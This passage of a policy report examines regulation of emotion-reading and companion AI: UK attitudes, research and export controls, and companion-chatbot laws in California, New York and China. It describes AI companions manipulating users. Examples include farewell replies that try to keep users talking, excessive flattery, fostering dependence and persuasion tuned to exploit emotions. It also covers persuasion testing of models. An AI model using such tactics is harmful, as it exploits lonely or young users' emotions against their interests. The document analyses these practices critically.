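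These strict rules are defensible because a small company's software can misjudge people as badly as a large company's, and autistic users need accurate software as much as shops do. Schools also lose little for now, because emotion sensing has rarely improved learning in trials. If better evidence appeared, the EU could exempt tutoring software that shows its emotion readings only to the pupil.

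### What British adults think of emotional manipulation

*On manipulation by emotional AI* examined how people in the UK, which is outside the EU, view emotion-reading technology. In 2021 the researchers held ten online focus groups with 46 people, who worked through a story about such devices in everyday life. Participants saw benefits, such as fun and more relevant content, but repeatedly raised manipulation when discussing social media and a toy dinosaur that responds to a child's voice and expressions. One man suspected that the toy would detect that a child was struggling to read and then sell the parents a product to help.

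The researchers then surveyed 2,068 adults in the summer of 2022. Only 19% were comfortable with campaigners using deepfakes and automated accounts to promote political and social causes, and 59% were uncomfortable. Opinion on the toy was more evenly divided, with 38% comfortable and 34% uncomfortable. But 68% were concerned about where the child's emotional data would go, and 63% about what the toy might say or advise. Older people were generally more worried than younger ones.

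The political question described "emotionally powerful but false messages", so the answers may reflect a dislike of lying more than of emotional influence. It also did not mention software that reads the recipient's feelings. The question about the toy's data gave advertisers as an example of who might get access, which may have prompted concern. The survey predates ChatGPT, and people who now confide in chatbots might answer differently.

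*On manipulation by emotional AI* recommends that regulators put precaution ahead of innovation where companies secretly exploit people's emotional weaknesses, though it acknowledges that evidence of actual manipulation is lacking or unclear. The toy results suggest a more specific priority, which is to limit how companies reuse emotional data. Many people accepted a machine that responds to a child's feelings, but most worried about what else a company might do with the information. Under the AI Act's duty to inform, parents would learn that the toy reads emotions, but the GDPR's limits on reusing data come closer to addressing this worry.

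## Controls beyond European law

The AI Act exempts military systems and has little force outside Europe, and its rules on emotion recognition don't cover text. Other controls can apply while a technique is still in the laboratory or after it has harmed someone.

| Point of control | Who would enforce it | Transfer it could stop | Helpful work it could hinder | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Conferences, funders, ethics committees | Reuse of recordings and conversations for a new purpose | Shared data for detecting depression | Ethics statements in use; review required in China |
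| Release | Developers, or regulators who review their tests | A general tool reaching any paying customer | Aids for blind or autistic people | Mostly voluntary; assessments required in China and, from 2027, California |
| Sale | Suppliers, export authorities, public buyers, courts | Software going to a security service, or user data to a new owner | Care technology sold abroad | Some export controls; purchasing conditions mostly an idea |
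| Use | State attorneys general, Chinese regulators | A trusted companion turned to selling or to prolonging use | Tutors and companions that ask how people feel | Law in California, New York and China |
| Harm | Courts | None directly, though damages may deter others | Products from small or cautious companies | Lawsuits under way |

### Research

ACII, the main conference on affective computing, has asked authors since 2022 to include a statement on the ethical impact of their work. Reviewers can use the statement to question a paper, but the conference cannot control what readers do with the paper after publication. The Patna researchers who developed the empathetic charity chatbot warned of misuse but also published their method, including the weights in the reward formula.

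The boards that protect research volunteers don't fill this gap. Under US federal rules, boards should not count the long-range effects of applying a study's findings among its risks. A board would consider whether a persuasive chatbot might upset the people in an experiment, but not what a casino might do with the results.

Licences can limit the reuse of data. Facebook released EmpatheticDialogues for non-commercial use only. This did not stop the Patna project, which was academic research. A licence restricted to emotional support would have stopped it, but would have kept the data from researchers who study manipulation in order to expose it. Developers also need such collections less now that general language models can write sympathetic conversations on request. The case for restricting access is much stronger for recordings like the SimSensei interviews, in which real people described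 their symptoms.

A dual-use review would consider how the casino might use the research as well as how the research affects the volunteers. China now requires something similar. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up ethics committees, and experts must further review certain high-risk projects that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health. Latham & Watkins dates the rules to 20 March 2026, while 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, say ten government departments published them on 2 April.

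Such a committee could reasonably delay a project that planned to train a sales system on therapy recordings, but it is less likely to restrain a state. The institute that GoLaxy grew out of would be reviewing its own work. A European committee might well approve the Zagreb plan for calming whole populations, because the plan's stated purpose is defence against propaganda.

### Release

In June 2022 Microsoft announced that its Azure Face service would retire the features that predicted emotion, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup from faces (Microsoft, 2022). New customers lost access at once, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023 (How, *Microsoft retires facial analysis capability under responsible AI*). Microsoft kept the features for accessibility tools such as Seeing AI, its app for blind people.

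Microsoft's later documentation lists only emotion and gender detection as retired. Customers with an approved purpose can request the other facial analysis features, including smile detection, which provides most of what is needed to test an advertisement.

The withdrawal was also narrower than many headlines implied. Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* noted that it applied only to Azure Face, and that Microsoft promised only careful analysis of its other systems that infer emotion. Advertisers had plenty of alternatives. Haynes (2022), in *Microsoft's Azure Face AI Platform Phasing Out Emotion, Identity Measurements*, noted that companies selling software for advertising screens commonly marketed the same features, sometimes for changing the message to suit whoever was looking. When one supplier withdraws, misuse becomes only slightly harder,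 and only for a short time.

The IEEE, a professional body that writes technical standards, has tried to set rules for everyone. Its *Standard for Ethical Considerations in Emulated Empathy in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2024), known as IEEE 7014, gives guidance on designing, using and retiring systems that imitate aspects of empathy. According to its working group's page, the standard aims to protect users from "bias, abuse or exploitation", and the group has held no official meetings since publication. Another group, chaired by Andrew McStay, who criticised the AI Act's treatment of call centres, wrote IEEE's *Approved Draft Recommended Practice for Ethical Considerations of Emulated Empathy* (2026). It was approved on 12 February and extends the guidance to general-purpose AI sold as companions, assistants or co-pilots.

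The IEEE lists both documents as active, which means it has not withdrawn them. The listing does not show that anyone follows them, and compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A standard can still help a hospital decide what to ask a supplier.

Developers could also test how well a model persuades people before releasing it. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks its main safety framework tracks, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework that September. Both frameworks are company policies. China requires a safety assessment before launch, and California will require a risk assessment from July 2027, but neither specifically requires measuring how persuasive a model is.

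A bare score for persuasiveness would not be very informative, because a model that can talk people into signing a petition can probably also talk them into physiotherapy. It would be better to copy the trial of hidden objectives by Sabour and colleagues, and count how many people choose a harmful option after talking to the product as it will be sold and after talking to a neutral version. The number of people needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

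n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares choosing the harmful option. If the neutral version leads 30% of people to a harmful choice and the product leads 40%, about 350 people per group are enough. If the product leads 32%, the test needs about 8,400 per group. A large company could afford that, and with a million users a two-point rise would mean 20,000 more harmful choices. For a small developer the bill could exceed the cost of building the product. Simulated users would be cheaper, but they have so far been a poor guide to how people respond.

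### Sale

Hume AI, an American company that sells software for reading and producing emotional speech, controls misuse through its terms. Customers must follow guidelines from the Hume Initiative, a non-profit linked to the company, which prohibit manipulation, deception and psychological warfare. Hume can cut off customers it finds breaking them. In January 2026 Google DeepMind hired Hume's founder, Alan Cowen, and several of its engineers as part of a licensing agreement, while Hume stayed in business. Nothing suggests that they went on to work on manipulation, but usage rules for customers don't control how former employees use what they know.

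Export licences could stop a firm from selling emotion-reading software to a foreign security service. The European Commission's 2024 guidelines on exporting surveillance technology list facial and emotion recognition among the products that may need a licence, depending on their design and the buyer's likely use. The United States has restricted exports to Sugon, an investor in GoLaxy, since 2019. Such restrictions can make advanced chips harder to get, but they would do little to stop the work described in GoLaxy's documents. That work is mostly ordinary sentiment analysis, and Chinese laboratories already make the best language models that anyone can download. Licensing could also make a foreign clinic wait months to import a rehabilitation robot.

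Public buyers have more influence over care technology. Washington State's Medicaid programme pays for ElliQ, so the state could demand a numerical limit on how often the robot approaches its user, a ban on using conversations for sales, and deletion of the data if the company changes hands, though none of these is a known term of its agreement. The maker has already promised in its code of ethics not to use conversations for sales, and a contract would stop it from dropping that promise without notice. The attorneys general in the Character.AI bankruptcy asked for similar protections, but only after the company had collected the conversations and run out of money.

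### Companion laws in California, New York and China

California and New York first regulated companion chatbots in 2025, and both have since passed stricter laws for children. China's measures protect adults too. The table draws on law firms' summaries for New York's first law and China's measures, and on the legal texts for the other laws, including California's first, California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025).

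| Law and start date | Emotional manipulation | Dependence | Advertising | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 (5 November 2025) | No rule | No rule beyond repeated notices | No rule | At the start and every three hours, for all users |
| California, SB 243 (1 January 2026) | No rule | Break reminders every three hours for known minors | No rule | If a reasonable user might think the chatbot human |
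| China, interim measures (15 July 2026) | Banned if it leads users to unreasonable decisions that harm their interests | Inducing it is banned | No specific ban, but limits on sharing users' data | For all users |
| New York, S9051B (1 January 2027) | Emotional appeals and flattery banned for minors | Simulated relationships banned for minors | No rule | Claims to be human or have feelings banned for minors |
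| California, SB 1119 (mostly 1 July 2027) | Listed tactics restricted for children | Encouraging emotional reliance restricted; time limits | No targeting of children from their conversations | Repeated notices for children |

The 2025 New York and California laws mostly require companies to disclose that the chatbot is a machine and to have a plan for users who mention suicide. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*, New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, while injured users in California can sue. The July 2025 version of California's SB 243 would also have made companies take reasonable steps against emotionally manipulative strategies for prolonging use, but lawmakers removed that requirement before passing the bill (California Legislature, 2025). Disclosure would not have changed much in the farewell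 experiments, where participants already knew they were talking to an AI.

China's measures come closest to dealing with farewells that try to keep users talking. When a user asks to leave, the provider must end the service promptly and not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction. A reply such as "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" seems a clear breach, and a regulator would not have to prove that it caused harm. Providers also need explicit consent to share conversations with third parties and separate consent to train models on the sensitive information in them.

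The fines are small. The highest is 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, and it applies only when a violation endangers life or health and has harmful consequences. An app with a million users would recover that by earning an extra 0.20 yuan from each. The regulators' power to close the service is the more serious threat. The same measures forbid content that spreads rumours or violates "socialist core values", and the Cyberspace Administration helps to enforce them. Party cyberspace committees were among GoLaxy's listed customers, so these rules are unlikely to protect people from influence by the Chinese state.

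New York's new law, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), covers nearly any chatbot that converses with a minor and bans twelve features. Some of the bans target manipulation, such as encouraging secrecy or isolation, but others would prohibit good care. The chatbot may not bring up a minor's emotions unprompted, or use personal matters the minor disclosed more than twelve hours earlier. A mental health chatbot could therefore not ask a teenager on Wednesday about the panic attack she described on Monday. A tutor that noticed frustration and offered sympathy, as Affective AutoTutor did, might also break the law. The exemption for "research or technical assistance" might cover a tutor limited to algebra, but the act doesn't mention education, whereas China's measures explicitly exclude educational services.

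The governor signed the New York law on 28 October 2026, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it. The destruction order is unusual because it can address a data transfer that has already happened.

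California's SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025, is more specific. The enacted text, reproduced by CalMatters (2026), requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop an AI companion from discouraging breaks, claiming to feel emotion, flattering a child excessively or asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. By default, a child's sessions are limited to one hour and daily use to two hours, and only a parent can change these limits. A company that doesn't check ages must apply the child protections to all users, so some adults may benefit too.

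The advertising clause effectively bans emotional targeting of children. A company may choose an advertisement using a child's age, rough location, device and expressed interest in a product, but no other personal information from the conversation. It can therefore advertise shoes to a child who asks about running shoes, but it cannot choose an advertisement because a child sounds lonely. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, reports that OpenAI supported the law.

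辛 (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, contrasted an American approach that trusts users to choose for themselves, and intervenes only over dangers such as suicide, with a Chinese one that treats users as vulnerable and tries to protect their real relationships. The autumn laws have blurred that contrast for children, but it still describes the treatment of adults fairly well. Lonely adults are the companion apps' main paying customers.

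### Loyalty and audits

A duty of loyalty would cover adults and require a company to act in the interests of people who trust it, as a trustee must. The American legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed such a duty for companies that hold personal data, but none of the five laws above contains it. An earlier draft of SB 1119 included a general duty not to expose minors to unreasonable risks, but lawmakers removed that too.

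A duty of loyalty limits what a company may use a system to achieve, which most of the other controls do not. A company under this duty could not use a person's loneliness to sell them something that would harm them, whether it detected the loneliness from a face, a voice or a typed sentence. The duty would still let a robot encourage exercise that its user had asked for help with.

Courts would struggle to apply a duty of loyalty where people's interests are uncertain. If a care home resident refuses a pill, loyalty could mean respecting the refusal or protecting the resident's health. The home is also the paying customer, not the resident. Nor can a judge decide which candidate serves a voter's interests. In politics, the duty could sensibly require little more than that an assistant reveal whom it works for.

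SB 1119 requires independent audits of AI companions that children use. Existing products must have their first audit by 2029, and audits then repeat every two years. The operator chooses and pays the auditor but cannot make payment depend on the result. The full report stays confidential, but the public gets a summary. Companies with annual revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. The winning bid for Character.AI was a small fraction of $500 million, so the exemption probably covers many of the specialised companion apps that most need an audit.

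Outsiders can do part of this work without permission, as De Freitas and colleagues did with replies to users' farewells. But only an auditor with access to internal experiments could find out whether the companies had tested those replies and kept the ones that worked.

### Whether special controls are needed

Anyone can already get a sympathetic and persuasive message from a general language model, so restricting specialised emotion-reading products would take tools away from people who need them, such as autistic users, while barely hindering propagandists. This is a good argument against export licences for software and against expecting much from a single company's withdrawal. It is a weaker argument against rules on conduct, because a ban on obstructing users who try to end a conversation applies whichever model wrote the reply.

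Definitions cause more trouble. New York's Article 47 covers only systems that remember past conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions and sustain personal dialogue, so a company could escape it by dropping the questions. The state's new law avoids that loophole by covering almost everything. When China published its draft, Carnegie Endowment (2026) observed that it might apply either to companions alone or to virtually all chatbots. The final measures exclude work assistants, although people confide in those too. 董 and 汪 (2026) still find the central concepts poorly defined and the duties of different suppliers unclear in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*. They also want the rules to consider a user's mental state as well as age. That would protect more people, but a company would have to assess every user's mental health to comply.

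Lawmakers can reduce the problem by naming acts instead of product types. "Soliciting gifts to maintain the relationship" is easier to recognise than "a companion". Lists of acts also have drawbacks, as New York's ban on unprompted emotional questions shows, and American courts may treat some of these rules as restrictions on speech. According to the California State Assembly, a coalition led by the state's chamber of commerce called the duties in California's law overly prescriptive, and another business group said the law would burden start-ups disproportionately. The revenue threshold for audits addresses part of that complaint but leaves small apps unaudited.

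Existing consumer law may forbid the worst conduct. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults. JD Supra's *New York Laws "RAISE" the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* reports that Kentucky had earlier brought the first state case against an AI companion company. These laws apply without a definition of emotion or companionship, and a claim that a chatbot will suffer if its user leaves looks like ordinary deception.

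But lawsuits come after the injury and can take years, and a user who was kept talking for an extra minute has no loss worth suing over. Consumer law also deals with trade, so it offers little against a government's fake accounts. Specific rules are most useful for small harms repeated across millions of conversations, which users would never take to court. The OpenAI case could matter more for American adults than any of the new state laws, which mostly leave them out, if the judges accept that emotional deception by a chatbot is a deceptive trade practice.
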